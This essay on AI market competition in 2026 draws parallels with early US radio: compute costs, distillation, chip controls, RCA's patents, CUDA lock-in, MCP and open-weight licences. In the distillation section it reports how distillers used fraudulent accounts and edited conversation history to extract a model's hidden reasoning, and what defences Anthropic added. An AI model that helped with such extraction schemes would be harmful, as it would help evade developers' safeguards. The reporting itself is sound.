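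Revenue growth can be used to test whether AI fits Sutton's story of escalation. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). That is at least a 42-fold increase in under three years. If the fixed cost had stayed the same, the number of firms at the frontier should have risen by a factor of √42, or about 6.5. There are about five now, which would imply fewer than one at the end of 2023, so the cost of competing must have risen almost as fast as the market.

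This test is rough because it treats two companies' revenue as the whole market and assumes identical firms that earn enough to cover their costs, while in fact investors are funding much of the current spending in the hope of later sales. In 2026 revenue has also grown faster than compute spending, which in the model would make room for one or two more competitors, but spending may soon catch up. In *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) calculates from the company's draft prospectus that its commitments could reach $750 billion over the coming years, including $111 billion to Google's cloud business and $110 billion to Amazon's.

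Data centre owners spend the most. Epoch AI projects that the biggest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Little of it is a sunk cost for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. If a tenant fails, the owner can rent the same machines to someone else.

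A newcomer can therefore rent computing power instead of building a data centre, but it has to rent on the scale its rivals use. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That may be much less true of a company with no revenue than of one whose revenue multiplies every year.

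The leading AI companies spend far more on compute than the main publishers of open weights. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet the best open models are only months behind. If spending alone determined how good models were, the open ones would be much further behind, so something has been making it cheaper to follow than to lead.

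### Cheaper ways to train

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He was replying to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. He also wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

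Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure pretraining on different data, so comparing their pretraining results is unreliable.

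The largest models may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the news undermined plans to police AI by monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that an even larger model, which Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. At $2 an hour per chip, that run would cost about $2 billion.

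Cheaper training helps everyone who wants to build a model as good as last year's best, but it does not necessarily help poorer laboratories catch up. If a new method cuts the compute a model needs by a factor of three, a company with ten times the chips can use it too, and the tenfold gap remains.

Some methods widen the gap between laboratories with more and less computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, so a laboratory that can afford only the smaller run gains little.

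Finding better methods also takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. If two laboratories have equally good researchers but one has a tenth of the other's compute, the formula gives it 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of the other's rate of progress. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but almost any plausible values would leave the laboratory with less compute slower. The strongest laboratories can also use their own unreleased models for research, which increases the labour term in the formula.

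History also supports this. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced many of the most important inventions in language models, including reasoning models. But discoveries spread. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI introducing the first of its own, o1. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these later models, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, much less confidently, that training o1 took ten times as many.

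### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a faster way to follow a leading laboratory. Laboratories often use it to make small, cheap models from their own large ones. A competitor that trains on the large model's outputs gets part of the benefit of research it didn't pay for.

Distillation takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, according to Epoch AI, which thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three and has an interest in explaining their success this way.

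It is unclear how much compute distillation saves. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the estimated savings in pretraining compute were several-fold based on a test of hard science questions, and a hundredfold or more based on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that a distilled model may be good mainly at what it was taught. The distilled model's size also matters. On AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

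In Sutton's formula, the number of firms is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost, so the cost has to fall to a quarter for the number to double. Distillation might cut the cost by roughly that much for firms content to be a few months behind. It can't put a firm in the lead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from, and a leading laboratory can keep its best model private.

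Developers have begun to defend their models against distillation. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) suggests that its defenses reduced the data reaching distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Distillers mostly want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model distilled from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a standard programming test, compared with 71.8 percent for one distilled from summaries of that reasoning.

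Anthropic now stops newly created accounts from editing a conversation's history, which had been a way to extract hidden reasoning. It also runs a detector that wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand, lowers the limits of accounts that keep trying, and charges for the requests it blocks. These measures have cost it meaningful revenue, because distillers buy trillions of tokens. Zhou reports that Anthropic urged other providers to adopt similar measures because distillers will otherwise move to whichever service is least protected.

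The 8.6-point gap between the two distilled models gives some idea of how well the defence works. The model trained on summaries did noticeably worse, but it could still program well. If other companies follow Anthropic, open models will probably fall further behind over the next year. If open models keep pace instead, that would suggest distillation mattered less than American companies believe.

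### Training across many sites

The need for computing power would concentrate AI development less if groups could pool ordinary machines in many places. Large training runs usually happen in one building because thousands of chips must exchange results after every small step, over links far faster than the internet. A company with its own fast network can spread a run over several data centres, as Google did in 2023 when it trained Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 chips in different locations.

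Amateurs and small companies lack such a network, so they communicate less. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends a compressed record of what changed. The sites combine these records, update their copies and continue. Training is slightly less efficient this way because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

A run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, in early 2026, with participants joining over the ordinary internet. Its developers described the run as the largest of its type up to then. They used about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1 and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

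A volunteer project can train a useful model, but one far behind the frontier. Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines better, since each can work through tasks on its own and send back only the results. Distributed training still takes a great many AI chips, though, and a few large companies own most of them.

Another route avoids giant models altogether. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that the compute needed for large general models shuts out most developers, and propose software that sends each question to whichever of thousands of smaller models handles it best. Several of these researchers work for Martian, a company that sells such routing. Their proposal would create a market with many buyers wanting different things, the kind in which Sutton expects escalation to stop early. A serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that people like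 to use one product for everything.

### Chip controls

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China resemble the allocation of radio frequencies more than anything else that makes computing power scarce. In both cases officials decide who may have a limited resource, and the Commerce Department, which assigned wavelengths under Hoover, issues the export licences. But the government rationed frequencies because they were already scarce, whereas the export controls deliberately create a shortage for national security. Coase's argument against rationing by officials doesn't settle whether that purpose is a good one.

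Anthropic supports the controls, and many of the companies they hold back are its competitors. In its July statement, it argued that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than American companies can, and that distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the controls. It also opposed a ban on open weights.

The controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories had not changed much, which would explain why the gap in ability had not either. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years, because American companies were building far more data centres, but it was less sure about the longer term. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between the two countries' AI may be widening.

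Kaplan's disclosure helps explain why the controls work slowly. A run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 100 days would occupy only about 3 percent of the computing power that Chinese companies own. A shortage on that scale cannot prevent one such run, but it limits how many experiments a company can do beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards. Open weights may partly ease the limit on customers, since a developer that publishes its model leaves much of the serving to hosts with their own chips.

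Chinese laboratories have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which avoided the need to import them. The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November 2026, aims to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

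Suppose that Moonshot's models are four months behind the frontier at release and that the frontier advances steadily. If it released a new model every six months, its best model would be seven months behind on average, because that model would be three months old on average. With one release a year, the average would be ten months and the maximum sixteen, even if each new model were still only four months behind at release. Users of open models would notice a smaller lag if several developers released theirs at different times of the year. But the rule applies to all Chinese companies, and most of the leading open-weight models come from them.

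## Patents, telephone lines and technical standards

A company that owns something its rivals all need can hold them back even without a licensing law or a shortage. In early radio, rivals needed the patents on vacuum tubes and their circuits, and the long-distance telephone lines that joined stations into networks. Nobody in AI has assembled a comparable set of patents, but developers depend on Nvidia's software, the cloud companies' marketplaces, a few shared libraries and protocols, and the terms of use attached to downloaded model weights.

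### How a patent deadlock produced the Radio Corporation of America

A vacuum tube is a sealed bulb in which a heated filament gives off electrons. A tube with two elements can detect a radio signal, and one with three, a triode, can also amplify it. The Marconi company held the patent on the two-element tube, and the inventor Lee de Forest had patented the triode. In September 1916 a court found that each had infringed the other's patent. As a result, neither could make triodes, according to Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, a history of the business up to 1941.

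The First World War suspended the problem, because the government let makers of military equipment use any American patent. The problem returned after the war, and in 1919 the Navy found that none of its suppliers owned enough patents to build a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's. The telephone company AT&T had bought de Forest's main rights, while General Electric had developed a better tube of its own. Between 1912 and 1926 the two companies fought about twenty Patent Office contests over who had invented what first.

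General Electric also made the best long-distance transmitter of the time. British Marconi offered to buy 24 of the transmitters at $127,000 each, plus a $1 million bonus, in return for exclusive rights. American naval officers did not want a British company to dominate the country's overseas radio. With their encouragement, General Electric instead bought control of Marconi's American subsidiary and, in October 1919, formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to take over the business.

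RCA later said that the government had asked for its creation. Oswald Schuette (1927), who spoke for rival manufacturers, disputed this in *Independent Radio Manufacturers Start Battle*, pointing out that Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had refused to approve the plan because he wanted public ownership. Both accounts can be true, since the naval officers who pressed for the company did not have their Secretary's support.

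RCA now had Marconi's patents but not AT&T's. In July 1920 General Electric and AT&T agreed to share their present and future radio patents for ten years without royalties, and AT&T bought $2.5 million of RCA stock. Westinghouse, which was not part of the agreement, bought the inventor Edwin Armstrong's circuit patents for $335,000. This made the company too important to ignore, and it joined the group in June 1921. RCA would sell the sets, buying 60 percent of them from General Electric and 40 percent from Westinghouse. The group, which also included the United Fruit Company, had rights to more than 2,000 patents.

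Companies can pool patents without shutting anyone out. In 1915 nearly all the leading American car makers except Ford agreed to share their patents free of charge, according to the magazine Radio Broadcast. The radio companies shared their inventions too, but they also divided the business among themselves. AT&T received exclusive rights in telephony, and General Electric received, almost as an afterthought, exclusive rights to make radio telephone equipment "for amateur purposes". Nobody had planned for broadcasting, and the agreements did not make clear who had the rights to it.

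### What an independent set maker had to pay

Small manufacturers could work around the pool at first. Many sold crystal sets, which had no tube and could use various minerals that the pool's patents did not cover. Before Armstrong sold his patents, he had licensed 17 other small firms to make sets for amateurs and experimenters in return for 5 percent of net sales. When broadcasting began, these firms sold their sets to the general public and began to undercut RCA.

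In August 1922 these firms offered RCA's group a 15 percent royalty, three times the old rate, if it did not limit how many sets they sold. RCA's patent committee recommended ending the talks and bringing several lawsuits at once, so that RCA would lose no time if one defendant went out of business. RCA evidently wanted to limit the firms' output more than it wanted the royalties.

Other firms worked around the patents with the neutrodyne, a circuit designed by Louis Hazeltine, a professor of electrical engineering. It did not squeal as the older tube sets did. The independents who backed it also restricted entry, through an association that charged new members $6,000 and capped membership at fourteen. By the time RCA's challenge came to trial, the public had bought an estimated $50 million worth of neutrodyne sets. In 1927 an appeals court ruled that their makers also needed two of the pool's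 patents, and from then on almost nobody could legally make an up-to-date receiver without RCA's permission.

RCA offered licences that year for 7.5 percent of the price of the whole packaged set, including the cabinet, on which it had no patent. It required a guarantee of $100,000 a year, according to Radio Broadcast's *Can The Serious Problem of Radio Patents Be Settled?*, and many firms found that they also had to pay Hazeltine's company 2.5 percent, with a guarantee of $30,000. A firm with sales of $500,000 would owe $50,000 at those percentages, but the guarantees would raise its bill to $130,000, or 26 percent of its sales. Both percentage royalties would exceed their guarantees only if sales were above $1.33 million. Maclauren reports that RCA never collected the $100,000 minimum but still restricted patent licences to the larger companies.

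The other conditions gave RCA some control over how its competitors ran their businesses. Competitors could not make the superheterodyne, the best type of receiver, which RCA kept for itself. They had to fit RCA's tubes in every new set, ask RCA's consent before transferring the patent licence in a merger, and offer it the use of their own patents. David Sarnoff, who ran RCA's commercial side, defended the condition on tubes by calling the tube "the neck of the bottle". A court later held that the condition broke antitrust law, and RCA's group paid de Forest's old company $1 million to settle.

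No monopoly in radio sets formed, although these conditions seemed to favor one. Maclaurin reprints an engineer's yearly count of manufacturers, and its columns are consistent if the totals are year-end figures.

| End of year | Radio manufacturers | Closed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 172 | 101 |
| 1925 | 215 | 215 |
| 1926 | 115 | 261 |
| 1927 | 72 | 69 |
| 1930 | 83 | 21 |
| 1934 | 110 | 0 |

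The number of manufacturers fell most in 1926, before RCA won the neutrodyne case or offered its 7.5 percent terms, and stopped falling once nearly all of them were paying RCA. Maclauren credits the patent campaign with substantially reducing the number of firms, and the threat of lawsuits since 1922 must have frightened some off. Still, 101 firms closed in 1924 and 215 in 1925, when anyone could start assembling sets with little money and many new firms were badly run. Ordinary business failure probably explains most of the decline.

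RCA could have licensed its patents more strictly. General Electric limited how many light bulbs other firms could make under its patents, and the Supreme Court upheld that system in 1926. But General Electric owned its lamp patents outright, while RCA's came from several companies, so a quota would have looked like a conspiracy. RCA also owned broadcasting stations. The Radio Act of 1927 required the new commission to cancel the station licences of any company that a court found guilty of monopolising radio through control of apparatus, as Time's *RPA v. RCA* explained. Small firms also had support in Congress. By one account, Senator Jim Reed of Missouri sat in Sarnoff's office and refused to leave until a constituent got his patent licence.

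In 1929 RCA opened its patents to all reputable manufacturers. It cut its royalty rate to 5 percent in 1932 and to 2.25 percent in 1939, after its biggest licensee, Philco, won a long court case over how to calculate royalties. By 1940 RCA made about 14 percent of American radio sets and Philco made nearly as many. Maclaurin's sales estimates give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 740 for set makers, compared with at least 4,600 for the radio networks in 1938. Set makers paid royalties to a competitor, but buyers had plenty of choice, and the average price of a set fell from $133 in 1929 to $35 in 1933.

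The toll may have done more harm to research. Maclaurin believes that licensees had little reason to invent anything fundamental, because the pool held so many patents and RCA had a claim on any patents they obtained.

### AT&T's transmitters and telephone lines

AT&T believed its share of the pool included broadcasting transmitters. From 1923 it pressed stations that used other makers' equipment to pay a one-time fee of $4 per watt, with a minimum of $500 and a maximum of $3,000, so a 50-watt station paid $10 per watt and a 1,000-watt station paid $3. Many broadcasters thought the agreement also banned them from selling airtime. Maclauren repeats this, but Radio Broadcast's *Licensing Broadcast Stations* (1924) withdrew the same claim after AT&T sent the magazine copies of its forms, which contained no such ban.

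Telephone lines gave AT&T much more power than the fees did. A network has to deliver one programme to many cities at once, and AT&T had the only long-distance wires that carried music well. When it opened its own New York station, WEAF, in 1922, it began refusing lines to competing stations. In June 1922 the local telephone company would not connect even the Navy's stations to a Baltimore ceremony where President Harding was speaking, although it gave a line to a Baltimore newspaper's station, as White recounts in *The Development of Radio Networks (1916-1941)*.

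RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse had pooled patents and ample money, but they spent four years looking for a substitute for AT&T's telephone lines and did not find one. They rented telegraph wires from Western Union, which hummed over long distances and sometimes picked up other people's telegraph messages. Westinghouse sent programmes between its stations by short wave, but the signal faded and skipped over nearby places. Meanwhile, AT&T's chain grew to 19 cities by early 1926.

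RCA and its partners eventually won because AT&T's legal position was weaker than its technical one. An arbitrator ruled that the 1920 agreement gave AT&T rights in telephone service but not in broadcasting. AT&T replied with a lawyer's opinion that the agreement, read that way, would violate antitrust law, but it was also tired of public anger about monopoly. In 1926 it sold WEAF to RCA for $1 million and left broadcasting, keeping the exclusive right to supply the wires. RCA and its partners got exclusive rights in broadcasting and formed NBC to run the stations.

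The settlement gave NBC a long head start. NBC took over a working chain and AT&T's best-known station, with a long-term contract for lines. Later networks had to build their chains from nothing, but they could rent the same wires. CBS did, and by 1934 it had more stations than NBC. AT&T had refused lines when it owned a network that competed with its customers, but after it sold the network, each new one was another customer.

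### The 1932 decree

The Justice Department sued RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T in 1930, claiming that they had used more than 4,000 patents to restrain trade. The case never came to trial. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse accepted a consent decree, a settlement that binds the parties like a judgment, while "stoutly insisting" that they had broken no law, Time reported. The court dismissed the claims against AT&T on the day it approved the decree, so the settlement left AT&T's control of the telephone lines unchanged.

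Under the decree in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up half their RCA common stock within three months and the rest within three years, and take their people off its board. The companies could no longer treat the patent rights in eight agreements as exclusive, or agree to divide up fields or territory. General Electric and Westinghouse stayed out of the radio set business for two and a half years so that RCA could establish itself.

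After the decree, RCA went on collecting royalties as an independent company, and the number of set makers it licensed rose to 55 by 1941. Its patents remained an antitrust problem for another generation. In 1958 it agreed to put about 100 colour television patents into a royalty-free pool and to make at least 12,000 others available to everyone free of charge. By then, nearly forty years after the original radio patent pool was founded, the firms that might have grown up without that pool had gone into other businesses or never started.

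### Nvidia's software

CUDA, a set of programming tools and libraries that Nvidia released in 2007, is the nearest thing in AI to the pool's tubes and circuits. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips. Researchers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning software with it, so someone who buys another company's chip may have to rewrite code, find new bugs and accept slower results for a while. In June 2024 France's competition authority named the industry's dependence on CUDA as a risk to competition.

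RCA charged radio manufacturers for its patents and required them to buy its tubes. Nvidia includes CUDA in the price of its chips instead of charging for it separately. Nvidia's terms also forbid reverse-engineering CUDA's output to run it on other companies' hardware.

But developers have ways around CUDA that radio makers lacked after 1927. Most AI researchers now write in PyTorch, a free toolkit that began at Meta and has belonged to a foundation since 2022. PyTorch uses CUDA on Nvidia chips, but it can use AMD's or Google's software on theirs. AMD also publishes tools that translate CUDA programs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. No court can order these companies to stop, because they have copied nothing that Nvidia owns.

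The cost of switching chips still favours large companies. Suppose that moving a laboratory's software to a new chip takes $2 million of engineers' time, and that the new chip is 10 percent cheaper. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on computing would recover the cost in about a week, while a start-up that spends $5 million a year would need four years. Small developers are therefore the ones locked in to CUDA. Coding models should reduce the cost of switching, since the translated program can be checked automatically against the original's results on the old chip.

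### Cloud marketplaces and model libraries

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace where businesses can rent models from many developers. A company that keeps its data with one of them can add a model to its existing bill, under a contract its lawyers have already approved. A developer that isn't listed has to win that approval from each customer separately.

The marketplace owners also train models, which puts them in AT&T's position of 1922 to 1926. So far they have mostly behaved as AT&T did after 1926. Google sells Anthropic's Claude alongside its own Gemini, presumably because it earns money either way and would lose customers to Amazon if it refused. The refusal most like AT&T's early ones came from a model developer. In June 2025, with only a few days' notice, Anthropic cut most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was reportedly about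 to buy. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Open weights make such a refusal much harder, because a customer turned away by one host can go to another. The remaining barrier is the expense and difficulty of leaving a cloud provider. In July 2025 the United Kingdom's competition authority concluded that technical obstacles and fees for moving data out were discouraging customers from switching. The European Union's Data Act is due to ban switching charges from January 2027.

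The model library Hugging Face has little control over access to open models, because users can host copies elsewhere. Much AI software does download models from its site by default, and the company can remove any of them. In 2022 it blocked access to a model that a researcher had trained on posts from an extremist message board. But when the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, programs that pointed to that page broke, and users soon put copies elsewhere. Developers can also release models without Hugging Face. The French developer Mistral released one of its best-known models in December 2023 by posting a link for a file-sharing network, and China has a large library of its own, Alibaba's ModelScope.

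A government could still apply pressure through Hugging Face, since one order to the American company would remove the main download page for thousands of Chinese models. That would inconvenience casual users but hardly affect anyone determined to get the models.

### The Model Context Protocol

AI models increasingly act through other software. They search company files, book meetings or change entries in a database. Each application once needed its own connection to each tool, so *m* applications and *n* tools required *m* × *n* connectors. If all of them follow one protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once:

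$$m \times n \;\rightarrow\; m + n$$

With 10 applications and 100 tools, a shared protocol replaces 1,000 connectors with 110. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Each tool has a small program, called a server, that gives the application a list of the tool's actions with a description of each. The model chooses an action, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within months, and Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers by the end of 2025.

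In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which looks after much of the world's shared software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its board controls money and membership, while the protocol's maintainers, led by people who built it at Anthropic, continued to set its technical direction.

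MCP passes most of the tests that RCA's patents failed. Anyone can implement it without asking, paying or handing over patents, and Anthropic can't withdraw it or start charging for it. If the maintainers favoured one company, other companies could continue developing the last acceptable version. HashiCorp's competitors did this after it restricted the terms of its widely used tool for managing cloud servers in August 2023. Within weeks, they had begun their own version from the last free release.

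Control could return through the directories of services that people can connect to ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic decide what goes in them. If a directory leaves out a small firm that follows the protocol perfectly, a billion people won't see it there. Radio had the same arrangement after 1926, when any network could rent telephone lines but a station needed a network's invitation to carry its programmes.

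Some AI standards are controlled by one company rather than a neutral body. Many hosts of open models copy the format of OpenAI's programming interface so that customers can switch to them by changing one address. This helps newcomers, but OpenAI alone decides how the format changes. In August 2025 it gave developers a year's notice that it would shut down one of its interfaces, the Assistants API, and told them to move to a newer one. Competitors that copy OpenAI's format have to adapt to such changes after OpenAI has decided on them.

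### Terms of use on open weights

Developers release open weights on widely varying terms. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss have standard licenses that allow nearly any use, including in commercial products. Other developers have kept more control.

| Model | Notable conditions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Keep the copyright notice |
| OpenAI gpt-oss (2025) | Keep the notices; patent rights end for a user who sues over patents in the model |
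| Moonshot Kimi K2 (2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Meta Llama 4 (2025) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; no rights for individuals or companies based in the European Union |

RCA's $100,000 guarantee kept out small firms and cost large ones nothing extra. Meta's and Moonshot's conditions instead apply only to companies that are already big. Meta's threshold keeps its largest rivals from building on Llama, but may never affect a start-up. The European exclusion is a more serious barrier because it depends on where a company is, and an excluded company has no way to comply.

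These terms are also hard to enforce. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and private use is hard to detect. Large companies will usually comply anyway, because their lawyers and customers ask what their products contain.

An owner can loosen a model's terms as well as tighten them. Until July 2024 Meta banned the use of Llama's outputs to improve other developers' models, and then it allowed this for anyone who put "Llama" in the new model's name. But an owner cannot easily change the terms of a model it has already released on permanent ones. Standard free terms such as gpt-oss's cannot be revoked while the user keeps to them, so a developer that wants more control has to wait for its next model. Weights differ from a protocol here, because users who reject a new model's terms are left with an old model that falls further behind every month, while users who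 reject a change to MCP can keep the old version and lose very little.

### Signs that a standard has become a barrier

A standard's popularity is poor evidence that it shuts anyone out, since nearly everyone may use it because it is free and works well. The history of radio suggests looking at how the standard's owner behaves and what others lose by refusing it.

The clearest warning sign would be an owner that supplies some customers but refuses a rival that meets the same published conditions, as AT&T did with its lines. The refusal would be more worrying if the owner had recently begun to compete with the firms it refused. Examples would be a cloud marketplace that dropped a rival's model shortly after launching its own, or a chatbot directory that rejected services resembling the chatbot maker's new products.

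An open standard can also become a barrier if its owner's products regularly use new features before the published version describes them, because competitors will always be catching up. Anyone can check this for MCP by comparing the dates when features appear in Claude or ChatGPT with the dates when the maintainers publish them.

Fees with a minimum deserve attention because the minimum falls hardest on the smallest firms. It also matters whether conditions reach beyond the thing supplied, as RCA's claims on cabinets, tubes and other people's patents did. A modern equivalent would be an Nvidia rule that gave access to new chips only to customers who didn't buy a competitor's.

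The most direct measure of the barrier is how hard it is for a competent small team to switch. Each year, a researcher could move the training of a typical open-weight model from CUDA to another maker's chip and record the engineers' hours and the loss of speed. If the hours fall, the barrier is shrinking, whatever Nvidia's market share. If they rise while large laboratories switch freely, CUDA is putting small developers at a disadvantage, as the 1927 guarantees did to small set makers.

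## Who paid for free broadcasts, and who pays for free models

Somebody had to pay for radio programmes, but listeners could tune in for free and stations couldn't shut out those who didn't pay. White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* quotes a London weekly that argued in January 1898, before anyone could broadcast speech, that nobody would pay to "shout to the world" if non-subscribers could benefit for free. Developers who publish model weights also can't shut out people who don't pay.

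### Why the early stations existed

Most station owners in 1922 ran their stations to help another business or mission. Jome (1925), in *Economics of the Radio Industry*, asked broadcasters why they had started. Of about 130 who replied, 44 hoped for publicity and goodwill, 31 wanted to help sell receivers, and others enjoyed broadcasting.

A small station was cheap to open. Of the 106 stations that told Jome what they had spent, 51 had spent $3,000 or less. Nearly all of these belonged to colleges and churches, which often built their own equipment. But a station that cost $100 to build cost about $75 a year to run, and hardly any had an income. Only three of 110 stations received fairly regular contributions from listeners. The owner of a 500-watt station in the Midwest had put about $50,000 into radio in a year, including $700 a month for performers, and received no cash in return. One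 newspaper found that its station did not raise circulation.

Costs also rose as the novelty wore off. Performers who had appeared for the thrill began to ask for money. The composers' society wanted royalties, usually $500 a year, and AT&T wanted its patent fee. Listeners who had once been happy to hear any voice now expected good music, and more than a third of stations were disappointed by how few thank-you cards they received.

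### Closures before there was a commission

The Commerce Department kept a monthly count of stations, which Jome reprints. It shows how many closed while anyone could still get a licence.

| Period | Opened | Closed | On the air at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 1921 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 1922 | 642 | 94 | 576 |
| 1923 | 249 | 298 | 527 |
| January to August 1924 | 186 | 180 | 533 |

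In three years, 1,105 stations opened and 572 closed. Closures in 1923 alone equaled about half the average number of stations on the air. The worst month was June 1924, when 81 stations closed. Jome blames royalty and patent demands, tougher competition, and the summer drop in listening. Some closures, as with the college stations, were probably only on paper.

In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission reviewed doubtful stations under General Order 32 and removed 62. In 1923, stations had closed without any government order at a rate of about 62 every eleven weeks. Lack of money therefore closed far more early stations than licensing did. But the total stayed above 500 because new owners kept replacing those who gave up. After 1927 the commission admitted few newcomers, so even a much lower rate of closure shrank the industry.

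### The search for someone to pay

People proposed many ways to fund radio in the early 1920s. White describes several that failed.

| Plan | Who would have paid | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A national service from government stations, 1921 | Taxpayers | Its champion, Postmaster General Will Hays, resigned, and private stations soon covered the country |
| A levy that large set makers would impose on themselves, 1922 | Manufacturers, in proportion to sales | People suspected that RCA would control the stations |
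| Scrambled programmes and coin-operated receivers, 1922 | Each listener | Nobody adopted the idea for radio at the time |
| A charge of $2 on each vacuum tube and 50 cents on each crystal, 1925 | Buyers of radio equipment | It needed a federal bureau to share out the money, and almost everyone ignored it |

Radio Broadcast's *Who Is to Pay for Broadcasting and How?* (1924) offered readers $500 for a workable plan. The winner proposed a charge on tubes, reasoning that the number of tubes in a receiver was a fair measure of how much its owner could hear.

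A Westinghouse executive suggested that endowments or federal subsidies could support five or six protected stations. In Kansas City, station WHB sold tickets to an "Invisible Theater", from $1 a year for the second balcony to $10 for a box. Everyone heard the same programme, so a ticket was in effect a donation. Jome thought the scheme had done fairly well for a voluntary one. Many other countries taxed receiver owners and gave broadcasters much of the money, but Hoover said in 1924 that he knew of no practical way to make listeners pay.

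Set makers had the best reason to pay for broadcasts, since nobody would buy a receiver with nothing to hear. *How Much It Costs to Broadcast* (Lescarboura 1926) explains that this could not last because a customer paid for a receiver once and then expected programmes every night for years, as if car makers had promised to build and maintain the roads. Competitors also benefited from programmes they had not paid for. RCA sold about $50 million of equipment in 1924, according to the Federal Communications Commission, while Jome estimates sales for the whole industry at about $175 million. If its broadcasts raised industry sales by $100, RCA could therefore expect to receive about $30 of it.

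In February 1922 AT&T announced "toll broadcasting", in which anyone could pay to use its station, much as they paid for a telephone call. The first customer, on 28 August, was a property company that bought fifteen minutes to promote apartments. Sales were slow, partly because other New York stations would carry similar programmes for free. In 1923 the station, WEAF, cost about $250,000 to run and earned less than half of that.

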